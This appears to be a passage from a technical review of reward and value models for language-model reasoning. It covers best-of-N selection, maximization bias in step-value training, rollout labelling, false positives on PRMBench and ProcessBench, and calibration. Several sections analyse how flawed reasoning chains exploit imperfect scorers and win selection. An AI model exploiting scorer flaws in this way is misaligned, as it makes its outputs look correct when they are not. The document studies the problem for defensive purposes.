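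Some exploits are also rare among flawed chains. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, whether best-of-N finds one depends on how often the policy produces it and how many candidates there are. An exploit that appears in one chain in 1,000 will turn up in about 1.6% of pools of 16 candidates and about 23% of pools of 256.

Averaging several scorers reduces random noise but may not reduce systematic error. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to 500 competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If each judge accepted wrong answers half the time, independently of the others, only 14% would be accepted by that many. The judges probably make many of the same mistakes, in which case adding more judges would repeat them.

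### What to measure

In all four cases, one ratio determines whether selection favours flawed chains. Let L be the density of sound chains at a given score divided by the density of flawed chains at that score, with each density measured within its own group. The odds that a chain with that score is sound are the original odds multiplied by L. If L is below 1 among the highest scores, selecting those chains raises the share that are flawed, whatever the cause.

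| Error | L at very high scores | Best-of-N with many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread | grows without limit | approaches the best quality available |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | falls to 1 | falls back to the average |
| Normal, wider for flawed chains | falls to 0 | ends up choosing flawed chains |
| Bonus for a feature | depends on who has the feature | can go either way |

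*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the accuracy that best-of-N sampling approaches as N grows. If the policy is right with probability p, the limit is Lp / (Lp + 1 − p), where L is how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to score at the top of the range. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, an L of 10 gives 81%, an L of 1 gives 30%, and an L of 0.5 gives 18%.

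The direct test is therefore to generate many chains per problem, label them independently of the scorer, and compare the share of sound chains among the top-scoring ones with the share among all of them. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per problem. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers scoring in the top eighth were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one set of short programming problems. In the worst of these, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave an accuracy 17 percentage points lower than choosing one at random. The result also depended on which model had written the programs, since choosing by one reward model's top scores helped with a Llama model's programs but hurt with a Claude model's.

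That test shows whether flawed chains gain, but not why. To find the cause, one would have to:

- compare the spread of the errors for sound and flawed chains, which reveals unequal noise;
- plot how quickly high scores become rare among flawed chains, which reveals heavy tails;
- train several scorers on different data and see whether they overrate the same chains, which suggests systematic error;
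- change the suspected feature while keeping the reasoning fixed, and see whether the score moves.

The labels need care. Gui and colleagues checked only final results, so their count of correct answers may include flawed chains.

A scorer that works well with few candidates may also fail with many. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, and a small test may contain hardly any such chains. Dorner and colleagues prove that two scorers can give identical accuracy with few candidates, yet one can reach 100% and the other fall to zero as the number of candidates grows.

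### When overestimation helps

Misranking can be useful while a system is still learning. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a version of the earlier left-or-right example. When the noisy rewards on the left were slightly negative on average, as in the original, overestimation slowed learning. When they were slightly positive, overestimation drew the agent to the left, which was now the better side, and Q-learning learned fastest. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy.

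Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning*, found the same split in simulated robots. They trained two critics and used the higher estimate. Of the four versions they compared, this one did best on two tasks, Reacher and Swimmer, and worst on four others.

This benefit depends on the agent correcting its estimate later. The agent tries an overrated action, sees the actual reward and lowers its estimate. A search that returns its top-scoring chain to a user doesn't include this correction. Training on final answers does lower the estimate for an overrated chain that ends in a wrong answer. But if a flawed chain happens to reach the right answer, the reward confirms the high estimate.

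## How are step values learned, and where does a maximum enter?

Whether training inflates a value model's estimates depends mainly on the target, the number the model learns to predict for each prefix. The target can be the average result of several rollouts, the best result among them, or the highest score the model itself gives to any possible next step. Thrun and Schwartz analysed the third kind, which is rarer in language-model reasoning than frequent mentions of Q-values suggest.

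### Averaging the rollouts

The simplest target is the rollout average, K/N for K successes in N rollouts. This average is unbiased, as *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) notes. Noise in the labels doesn't bias the trained network's predictions upwards either, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the network predicts the mean label. If many similar prefixes have a true value of 0.8 and labels ranging from 0.5 to 1, the network's best prediction is still 0.8.

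A large network can memorise individual labels, though. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns about this and proposes treating the label as a count, K successes in N trials, so that 40 out of 80 carries more weight than 4 out of 8. Memorised noise makes the scores less reliable, so the highest score in a search will be further above the true value. But no training target includes a score that was selected for being the highest.

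Averaging can also happen during search. *ReST-RL* (2025) estimates the value of a prefix by sampling several next steps and averaging the value model's scores for them. The proof that this reduces variance assumes the scores are right on average, so the method does not correct a value model that is already too optimistic.

### When one success is enough

To label reasoning steps without human annotators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a model with 7 billion parameters complete each partial solution eight times. They defined a soft label, which is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer (K/N), and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. They trained on the hard labels for convenience, because an ordinary language model can then output one of two special tokens, meaning "has potential" or "no potential".

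The hard label is the maximum of eight results, one per completion, each either 1 or 0. If a step has a true value of p under the completing model, it gets a good label with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of completions (here, eight).

| True value of the step | Good label with 8 rollouts | Good label with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% |
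| 0.2 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Step D in the tank problem, which turns 64/16 = 4 into "4/10 full", has a value of 0.1. It would get a hard label of 1 (good) 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. More rollouts make an average more accurate, but they also make a hard label of 1 more likely for every step that has any chance of leading to a correct answer.

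The formula rises with p, so hard labels still put steps in the right order on average, but they shrink the differences between the better steps. With eight rollouts, a step with a value of 0.5 and one with a value of 0.9 both get good labels at least 99.6% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.004, so a network's ordinary errors can easily reverse their order.

For step D, 0.57 is too high as an estimate of V_π, which is 0.1, but too low as an estimate of V_best. A good continuation exists, so V_best is 1 if only the final answer counts. A successful rollout proves that a good continuation exists, so the best rollout can never overstate V_best. The maximum is taken over actual results, so it doesn't select chance overestimates as a maximum over estimates does. No label depends on another, so errors don't compound from one label to the next.

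Hard labels can also be too low. *SCAN* (2025), which uses the same labelling rule, traces the noise to mistakes by the completing model. If that model is too weak to reach the right answer from a correct step, the step is labelled incorrect.

Recording how many rollouts succeed, rather than only whether any did, would help identify doubtful labels. Suppose half of all steps are sound with a value of 0.8, and half are flawed with a value of 0.1. With eight rollouts, 36% of the positive labels go to flawed steps. Of the steps with exactly three successes, 78% are flawed, compared with 9% of those with exactly four. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the general result that a positive label becomes more reliable as the number of successes rises. Solutions whose positive steps have high success rates therefore make cleaner training data.

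Even so, hard labels can work better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained PRMs on both kinds of label, using eight completions per step. On 3 million samples, the difference was small. They then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed about the errors, which removed half of the samples. On the remaining 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better. They attribute this partly to soft labels giving many completely correct steps less than 1, which blurs the line between correct and incorrect. Because their networks were meant to judge correctness, a success rate of 0.8 on a correct step is a labelling error.

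A maximum can also enter through the choice of training data, where it isn't visible in the loss function. In *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), the training set contains only the highest-reward attempt out of several at each task, which the paper describes as a hard maximum.

### Q∗ and the bootstrapped maximum

The clearest case of a maximum over estimates is in Q∗, the search system by Wang, Deng and colleagues. They wanted to estimate V_best and proposed several ways to label the training data. One is fitted Q-iteration, which works like this:

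1. Sample several solutions to each training problem and cut them into steps.
2. Label the last step of each solution with its reward, 1 or 0.
3. For every earlier step, take the language model's top K proposals for the next step, score them with the current network, and use the highest score as the label, after any discount.
4. Train a new network on these labels, then go back to stage 2.

In symbols, the label for an unfinished prefix s in round ℓ is:

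y_ℓ(s) = γ · max over the top K next steps a of V_(ℓ−1)(s + a)

V_(ℓ−1) is the network from the previous round. This is the backup from Thrun and Schwartz's analysis, so the earlier worst-case sum applies. Wang, Deng and colleagues worked with solutions that averaged 4.5 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 11 on MATH, a set of competition problems. With six equally good candidates and independent errors of up to 0.1 either way, the first step's value would be about 0.25 too high on GSM8K and 0.71 too high on MATH, before any cap.

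A second danger in stage 3 is that the language model's proposals may not appear in any of the sampled solutions. No observed reward then directly corrects their scores, yet one of those scores can still be the maximum.

Another option in Q∗ is to run many rollouts or a tree search from each step and label the step with the best total reward found. Since the only reward comes at the end, the label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The last option is to have a stronger model, such as GPT-4, finish the solution and to use the resulting reward as the label. This involves no maximum, because the label reflects the stronger model's continuation rather than the best possible one.

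Wang, Deng and colleagues report that learning from rollouts seemed the most effective and robust way to get precise labels, but they give no figures for the comparison. Overestimation spoiling the bootstrapped labels could explain their preference, but other explanations fit equally well. For example, fitted Q-iteration passes information back only one step per round, so too few rounds would leave early steps poorly labelled.

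The published results therefore provide little evidence about bootstrapped maxima, but they show that a value model trained on best-rollout labels can be useful. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters got 65.2% right alone, 74.5% when the value model picked the best of several complete answers, and 78.8% when the value model also guided the search. Adding a PRM raised this to 80.8%. On MATH, another version of the model got 41.9% right alone, 46.8% when the value model picked the answer, and 49.1% when it also guided the search.

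Q∗ still takes a maximum at three points in its search. It scores an unfinished prefix by the highest value among six proposed next steps, expands the waiting prefix with the highest score, and returns the highest-scoring of six finished chains. The waiting prefixes can differ in length, and fitted Q-iteration inflates the values of shorter ones more. Labels from that method might therefore have kept drawing the search back to short prefixes, a problem that rollout labels avoid.

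### Labels from a search tree

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS∗*, take their labels from the trees that Monte Carlo tree search builds. They count a step as correct if it leads to a right answer somewhere in the tree. Then they find m, the smallest number of further steps needed to reach a right answer, and calculate the target for each prefix from the target v of the prefix before it:

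new target = v ± (1 − v) / (m + 1)

The sign is plus for a correct step and minus for an incorrect one, and the target can't fall below 0. The question starts at 0. In a correct solution with four steps, the targets are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so they measure progress towards an answer rather than the chance of success. If the third step is wrong, m stays at 2 and the target drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

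Both ingredients are extreme values. A step counts as "correct" if at least one branch from it reaches the right answer, and m comes from the shortest successful branch. But both are computed from observed branches, so the targets contain no maximum over the network's own scores.

The network can still influence its later labels, because it guides the search that produces them. Suppose it overrates a flawed step from which 10% of attempts recover. If the search tries that step 16 times instead of four, the step's chance of being labelled correct rises from 34% to 81%. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues retrain the value model on new trees in each round, which could let an early error help produce labels that reinforce it, but they don't test for this.

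*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for language agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as online shopping or simulated housework. The system explores each task as a tree of actions and records the final reward of every branch. It then works backwards, giving each action its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the highest value among the actions that follow. A network then learns to predict these values.

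The formula looks like the one in Q-learning, but it takes the maximum over recorded rewards passed up a finished tree. If an action always has the same result, the highest recorded reward can't exceed the best achievable one. It will often be lower, because the system explores only a few branches and stops expanding those that yield no reward.

QLASS does inflate its targets in one way, by rescaling the values in each tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the best attempt at a shopping task earned only 0.4, the task's top target is still 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of actions within the task, so by itself it shouldn't make the agent choose badly.

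Lin and colleagues also compared their targets with averages, using the same trees to generate data for further training. The maximum gave the best results, followed by the average, which did slightly better than copying the final reward to every step. Labelling a step by its best outcome is therefore not a mistake in itself, at least when the outcomes are real.

### Softer maxima and later estimates

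Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, start from a Q-learning equation with a soft maximum. Their method reads values from the model's logits, the raw scores behind its choice of the next token. It also penalises the model for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, with a strength of β. The value of a prefix becomes:

β · ln Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(q(s, a) / β)

Here q(s, a) is the value of taking action a. The soft maximum is close to the weighted average when β is large and approaches the maximum when β is small. For the four openings in the tank problem, the average is 0.72 and the maximum is 0.90. The soft maximum is 0.76 with β = 1 and 0.86 with β = 0.1.

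Noise still pushes a soft maximum upwards, but less than an ordinary maximum. If the candidates are equally good, their errors are independent and no larger than 0.1 in either direction, and β = 0.1, a soft maximum overestimates by at most 0.016 per backup on average, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary maximum over six candidates.

The final version of ShiQ mostly avoids even this. It trains on the reward that the rest of the chain actually earned, minus the penalty along the way, so its targets don't depend on an estimate for the next prefix. It was designed this way because, with a single reward at the end, one-step targets carry the information back by only one token per update. Clavier and colleagues tested the method on conversation and on calling software functions, not on mathematical reasoning. They also warn that it has no safeguard against faults in the reward model.

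Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024), in *VerifierQ*, do apply bootstrapped Q-learning to the steps of mathematical solutions. They avoid listing possible next steps by using an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. With a weight of 0.9, values above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, so the estimate moves towards the maximum. They also halve the target:

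target = ½ · (reward for this step + γ · estimated maximum at the next prefix)

The halving is meant to keep values between 0 and 1, but it also stops inflation from building up. With six candidates, errors of up to 0.1 and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the total excess would level off at about 0.07, however long the chain. However, the value no longer represents a chance of success, because each later step has less than half the weight of the one before it.

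VerifierQ's step rewards come from the Math-Shepherd data, which labels a step 1 if at least one of eight rollouts from it succeeds. Each label is therefore already a maximum over rollouts, and VerifierQ then takes a second, bootstrapped maximum when it learns step values.

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains a PRM by temporal differences, bootstrapping along the chain the model wrote. The target for a prefix is the reward over the next one to three steps plus the discounted estimate for the prefix they lead to. At the end of the chain, the target uses the actual result instead of an estimate. The target never takes a maximum over alternative next steps.

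They also clamp targets to the range from 0 to 1. Each correct step has a listed reward of at least 1, so its one-step target is always 1, and an inflated later estimate can't raise it.

The table shows where the maximum enters each method's training.

| Method | Maximum in the training target | Classic maximization bias in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of rollouts | none | no |
| Math-Shepherd, hard labels | over observed results | no, but labels are far above V_π |
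| Q∗, fitted Q-iteration | over the network's estimates | yes |
| Q∗, best rollout | over observed results | no, but labels are far above V_π |
| ReST-MCTS∗ | over observed branches | no |
| QLASS | over observed rewards | no |
| VerifierQ | approximate, over the network's estimates | yes, reduced by halving |
| ShiQ, one-step version | soft, over the network's estimates | yes, reduced by softening |
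| ShiQ, final version | none over estimates for the next prefix | no |
| TDRM | none | no |

The bias can affect all of these value models during search, and it affects most of them only then. The critics in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and in ArCHer, which trains agents over several turns of conversation, also learn from what the policy wrote. The bias can affect them indirectly, when training moves the policy towards steps that the critic overrates.

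### Mistakes that a chain can take back

Later steps in a chain of text can correct almost any mistake, whereas a chess player can't take back the loss of a queen. Step D's V_best of 1 is therefore typical when only the final answer counts, as long as the policy can solve the problem and there is room left to write. A high value for a flawed step may be accurate but of almost no use to the search.

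A flawed step can still have a high value when the maximum is limited to a few proposals. Suppose that after step D the policy has a 5% chance of writing a correction at each of the next five steps, and that it always solves the problem after a correction. An ordinary continuation then succeeds 23% of the time. A search that sees six proposals at each step, and selects a correction whenever one appears, succeeds 79% of the time. So 0.79 is the true value of D for that search, even though D is wrong.

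Averages over rollouts have the same problem in a milder form. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the term "reflection-induced overestimation" for cases where a rollout corrects an earlier mistake and the mistaken step gets credit for the right answer. Whether this counts as overestimation depends on what the label is for. If the policy recovers from the mistake 23% of the time, then 0.23 is the correct V_π, but it is wrong as an estimate of the chance that the step is valid.

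The stricter reward that Cinquin and colleagues use removes this difficulty because it also requires valid steps. V_best is then 0 for flawed prefixes and 1 for sound ones, the widest possible gap, so only a very large scoring error could rank a flawed prefix above a sound one.

If scores must stay between 0 and 1, only flawed prefixes can be overestimated, because their true value is 0 and any error raises the score. With six flawed continuations and errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, the highest score averages 0.086, and a bootstrapped maximum would pass that overestimate back to the previous step. Sound prefixes have a true value of 1, so errors can only lower their scores, and taking the maximum over six sound continuations removes most of the shortfall.

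The stricter reward also needs a rule for retracted steps. If a chain can retract a mistake and still earn the full reward, every prefix becomes recoverable again, but otherwise the reward penalises chains that correct themselves. The stricter reward also requires checking each step, which can be done automatically for formal proofs but is much harder for mathematics in ordinary prose.

Rewarding each step is a compromise. In VerifierQ, a flawed step gets no reward but doesn't block later rewards. By the halved formula, an early sound step in a long, faultless solution has a value of about 0.99, while a flawed step followed by a perfect recovery has a value of about 0.49. These values clearly distinguish the two steps, provided the step labels are right.

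### The missing measurement

No published study appears to compare the estimates of a step-value model trained on bootstrapped maxima with the true values of the same steps. Studies usually report final accuracy, which depends on both the quality of the estimates and the effects of search.

The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who replaced important tokens in a few solutions with wrong ones and compared the scores. An ordinary PRM generally gave the wrong tokens higher values than VerifierQ did. They call this overestimation, but the PRM was trained without a bootstrapped maximum, so the example can't show what such a maximum does. Their plain Q-learning version performed about as well as the PRM on GSM8K, which suggests that bootstrapping didn't ruin the choice of answers there. They tested only a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

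Zhang, Cai and colleagues measure how much neighbouring estimates differ. The average difference was 0.174 for their PRM and 0.281 for one trained without temporal differences. Small differences don't show that the estimates are accurate, because if a network gave 0.9 to every unfinished prefix of a wrong solution, its estimates would not differ until the last step. The accuracy results were mixed. When choosing among 1,024 answers by a DeepSeek model, their PRM got 58.4% right and the other got 56.2%, but with 128 answers by a Llama model, theirs got 43.2% and the other got 44.4%.

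The missing experiment should be practical on short problems. For V_π, 400 rollouts per prefix would bring the standard error down to 0.025 or less. A network that estimates V_best would need a different reference, since V_best is properly higher than V_π. For that, one could fix six proposals at each of four steps and check all 1,296 complete chains. This would give the exact best achievable result from every prefix in that tree, and any estimate above it would be inflated.

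## Why do value models give flawed steps high scores?

A scorer can overrate flawed steps even if its training never takes a maximum over estimates. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the training data. They examined PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematics solutions with human labels for individual steps. Annotators marked 73.1% of the steps as correct, but only 14.2% of the chains are correct throughout. A single wrong step makes a chain flawed, even if all its other steps are correct. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, only about 15% of six-step chains would be free of errors.

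Most PRMs are also biased towards accepting steps. The table gives results on PRMBench, a test of error detection that Song, Su and colleagues introduced in *PRMBENCH* (2025).

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

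Qwen-PRM-7B, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released in 2025, accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. GenPRM is an exception, since it also rejects nearly half of the correct steps.

### What unbalanced labels can explain

If a network couldn't tell correct steps from incorrect ones at all, it would minimise the usual cross-entropy loss on PRM800K by giving every step a score of 0.731. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would accept every step.

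A network with more information about a step is also biased towards high scores. Suppose a step has a feature that is twice as common among incorrect steps as among correct ones. If the training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the step would have a 33% chance of being correct, and the scorer would reject it. With 73.1% of the training steps labelled correct, the chance is 58%, and the scorer accepts it.

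Each figure is the right probability for its own data. The imbalance multiplies the odds of every step by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The imbalance raises the false-positive rate at a fixed cut-off, but by itself it can't make a search rank a flawed step above a sound one.

PRM800K also can't be the direct cause for Qwen-PRM-7B, because Zhang and colleagues trained that model on rollout labels that a language-model judge had confirmed. Their data is probably imbalanced too, though, because they deleted every step after the first incorrect one. A flawed solution therefore contributes at most one incorrect step, however many correct steps come before it.

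### Training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to compare two possible next steps for the same prefix, one correct and one incorrect. The loss is:

−log σ(r_correct − r_incorrect)

Here r is the PRM's score for a step, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80, the ordinary loss still gives the 0.80 a large penalty and pushes it hard towards 0, while the pairwise loss only widens the gap.

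The PRM800K labels supplied about 26,000 training pairs. Later steps from the same chain also served as wrong continuations, because a step can be true and still come too early. These brought the total to about 220,000 pairs. Training started with pairs that had a large gap and moved to pairs with a small one.

| Training of Qwen-PRM-7B | False-positive rate | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
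| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Further training, ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Further training, pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect step, so the second row shows the effect of balanced data with the ordinary loss. The effect is small, which suggests that imbalance is not the main problem, or at least that further training on balanced data doesn't undo it. The pairwise loss had a much larger effect with far fewer pairs. PRISM rejects three times as many correct steps as the original model, so some of the improvement comes from being stricter in general. But Agrawal and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that PRISM had a better trade-off between accepting incorrect steps and rejecting correct ones.

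The researchers discarded pairs in which the original PRM scored the incorrect step higher, and their smallest training group starts at a gap of 0.1. Only 12,000 of the 26,000 human-labelled pairs remained, so in more than half of the pairs the PRM had either preferred the wrong step or preferred the right one by less than 0.1. Steps that annotators had labelled neutral may account for some of these. But the discarded pairs also include the mistakes most likely to mislead a search, and PRISM never trains on them.

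### A ceiling for best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that false positives limit what best-of-N can achieve. Suppose a scorer only accepts or rejects whole answers, and best-of-N picks at random among those it accepts. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and a the scorer's false-positive rate. If the scorer accepts every correct answer, then:

- correct, accepted answers make up a share p of the total;
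- wrong, accepted answers make up a share (1 − p)a.

With enough candidates, the scorer almost certainly accepts at least one. The accuracy then approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct:

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

For p = 0.4, a false-positive rate of 0.69 limits accuracy to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.69), or about 0.49. A rate of 0.47 limits it to about 0.59. Sampling more answers doesn't raise these limits. In the first case, four answers already bring accuracy to within 0.001 of the limit.

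Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives, meaning correct answers that the scorer rejects, only slow the approach to the ceiling, but their proof assumes there are no false positives. When both kinds of error occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling. The formula from Dorner and colleagues gives the ceiling as Lp / (Lp + 1 − p), where L = (1 − b)/a and b is the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects. With the measured rates for both errors, L rises from 1.38 to 1.85 and the ceiling from 0.48 to 0.55. The extra false negatives cancel nearly a quarter of the gain.

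These ceilings are only illustrations, because the formula needs error rates for whole answers and the measured rates are for single steps. Suppose a ten-step chain passes only if the scorer accepts every step, and the scorer's errors are independent. With the original PRM's rates, a sound chain passes 65% of the time and a chain with one incorrect step passes 47% of the time. The ratio is still 1.38, so the ceiling is again 0.48. But a chain with three incorrect steps passes only 25% of the time. If all wrong answers came from such chains, the ceiling would be 0.64.

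Real PRMs also give graded scores, so best-of-N can do better or worse than the ceiling, depending on whether sound or flawed chains score highest.

### How good are PRMs at finding errors?

The 69% false-positive rate depends partly on what PRMBench counts as an error. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert eight kinds of error into correct PRM800K solutions. Two of these are redundant steps and circular reasoning, and a redundant step can be true. From the published counts, these two kinds make up a little over a quarter of the incorrect steps. But this strict definition explains only part of the high rate, because even if Qwen-PRM-7B accepted every one of those steps, it would still be accepting about 58% of the rest.

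Inserted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open language models and asked experts with doctoral-level mathematical training to mark the first wrong step, if any, in each. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed. A scorer gets credit for a flawed solution only if it finds exactly that first wrong step, and for a sound one only if it finds no errors. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a scorer that accepts everything gets zero.

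| Scorer | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| R-PRM | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| People | – | 83.8 |

The Math-Shepherd PRM did worse on PRMBench than random guessing, which scores 50. R-PRM (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates an analysis of each step before judging it. Qwen-PRM had the best overall ProcessBench score in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), although the paper's own method beat it on one of the four problem sets. The general model in the table dates from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

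PRISM's improvement on PRMBench doesn't carry over well to ProcessBench. After its third round of training, PRISM found the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions to olympiad problems, up from 54.6%, but it passed only 72.6% of sound solutions, down from 85.5%. Its overall score fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on these problems and hardly changed on the two easier sets. The drop in false positives on PRMBench is therefore weak evidence that PRISM is better at recognising the errors models actually make.

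### Labels that excuse a lucky mistake

Rollout labels are another source of false positives, because a flawed step gets a good label when later steps happen to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from rollouts, a language-model judge and people.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing from 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
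| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, their own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was by far the best at detecting errors, despite having the smallest data set, but it was slightly worse at choosing answers than the one trained on the researchers' own rollout labels. This is probably because best-of-8 checks only final answers. If many correct answers come from solutions that contain a mistake, a PRM that detects the mistake will sometimes reject a correct answer and lose accuracy on this measure.

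ProcessBench includes solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so it allows a more direct test of whether rollout labels mark such steps as correct. Zhang and colleagues report how often each PRM finds the first error in these solutions. Subtracting these cases from the full results gives the same rate for solutions with wrong answers. The table compares two PRMs with the same starting model, one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and the other on human labels.

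| Problem set | Rollout labels: error behind a wrong answer | Rollout labels: error behind a right answer | Human labels: error behind a wrong answer | Human labels: error behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 10% | 48% | 50% |
| OlympiadBench | 8% | 4% | 37% | 32% |
| Omni-MATH | 5% | 1% | 31% | 28% |

The PRM trained on rollout labels was at most half as likely to find a mistake when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The PRM trained on human labels did about equally well in both cases on MATH, and only slightly worse with right answers on the harder sets. The two training sets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if rollout labels give high scores to mistakes that happen to lead to right answers. Better training helps PRMs find these mistakes, and Qwen-PRM-7B found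 68% of them on MATH and 56% on Omni-MATH.

Rollout labels also cause PRMs to give sound steps low scores. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the researchers' own rollouts passed only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 86% for the one trained on human labels. On problems this hard, the model completing the solutions may often fail even from correct steps. That could also be why results got steadily worse on both measures when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successful rollouts a step needed for a good label.

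Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that a rollout label depends on what comes after a step, so it doesn't locate the error. They tried training a PRM on final answers alone, with the worst prefix deciding the prediction for the whole chain. The PRM soon turned into an outcome reward model, giving a meaningful score only to the last prefix and the same trivial score to every earlier one. They avoided this by letting every prefix contribute to the prediction, with more weight on those that looked wrong.

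Some published PRMs have also shifted towards scoring the answer rather than the reasoning. For four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If a system ranks chains by their lowest step score, the ranking from such a PRM often depends on the answer, so a chain with a flawed step and a plausible answer can rank highly.

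### Early and late mistakes

A scorer's errors also depend on where in the chain a mistake occurs. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), Chen, He and colleagues compared a PRM with a value model on PRMBench. The PRM was better at detecting early mistakes, and the value model was better at detecting late ones.

It makes sense that the value model does worse early in the chain. If the policy has a 5% chance of correcting a mistake at each later step, as in the earlier example, it recovers about 40% of the time with ten steps left, but only about 10% with two. An early mistake therefore has a higher true value than a late one, which makes it harder to tell from a sound step. The value model also has to predict much more of the chain from an early prefix, so its estimates are probably noisier there.

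This combination is bad for search because most first errors in ProcessBench come early, in the first four steps for the two easier problem sets and between the second and sixth steps for the two harder ones.

Song and colleagues found that PRMs in general got better at detecting errors later in the chain, while the commercial language models stayed about the same. The Math-Shepherd PRM was one of those that improved, which fits Chen and colleagues' result, because its rollout labels make it a value model in practice. But ReasonEval-7B also improved, although it scores whether each step is valid. The difference between PRMs and value models may therefore depend on how they were trained as well as on what they predict. Chen and colleagues' own model, BiRM, combines both predictions in a weighted sum of the correctness of past steps and the chance of future success. It detected errors better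 than either the PRM or the value model at every stage of the chain.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of success. In an example from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. Scores tend to be too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance that a given language model will finish a partial solution correctly, and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) describes overestimation as typical of PRMs that haven't been recalibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also calls language-model judges badly overconfident when their scores come from the probability of the next token.

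Some of this overestimation comes from treating a PRM's score as the probability of solving the problem. A perfect PRM gives a correct step a score of 1, even if the policy solves the problem from there only 40% of the time.

*Know What You Don't Know* points out that poor calibration doesn't change the ranking if the scores keep the order of the true probabilities. It then does harm when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts a problem needs, because an inflated score makes the system stop too soon. Both papers on PRM calibration focus mainly on this use.

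Good calibration would be strong protection against choosing flawed chains. If 90% of chains with a score of 0.9 were sound, and 95% of those with a score of 0.95, choosing the higher-scoring chain could only improve the odds of getting a sound one. But the scores have to be calibrated among the candidates for a single problem. A scorer that gave 0.9 to every partial solution to an easy problem and 0.3 to every partial solution to a hard one could be perfectly calibrated on average and still be useless for choosing between steps. Calibration also has to hold for the highest scores, since those decide which chain is chosen.

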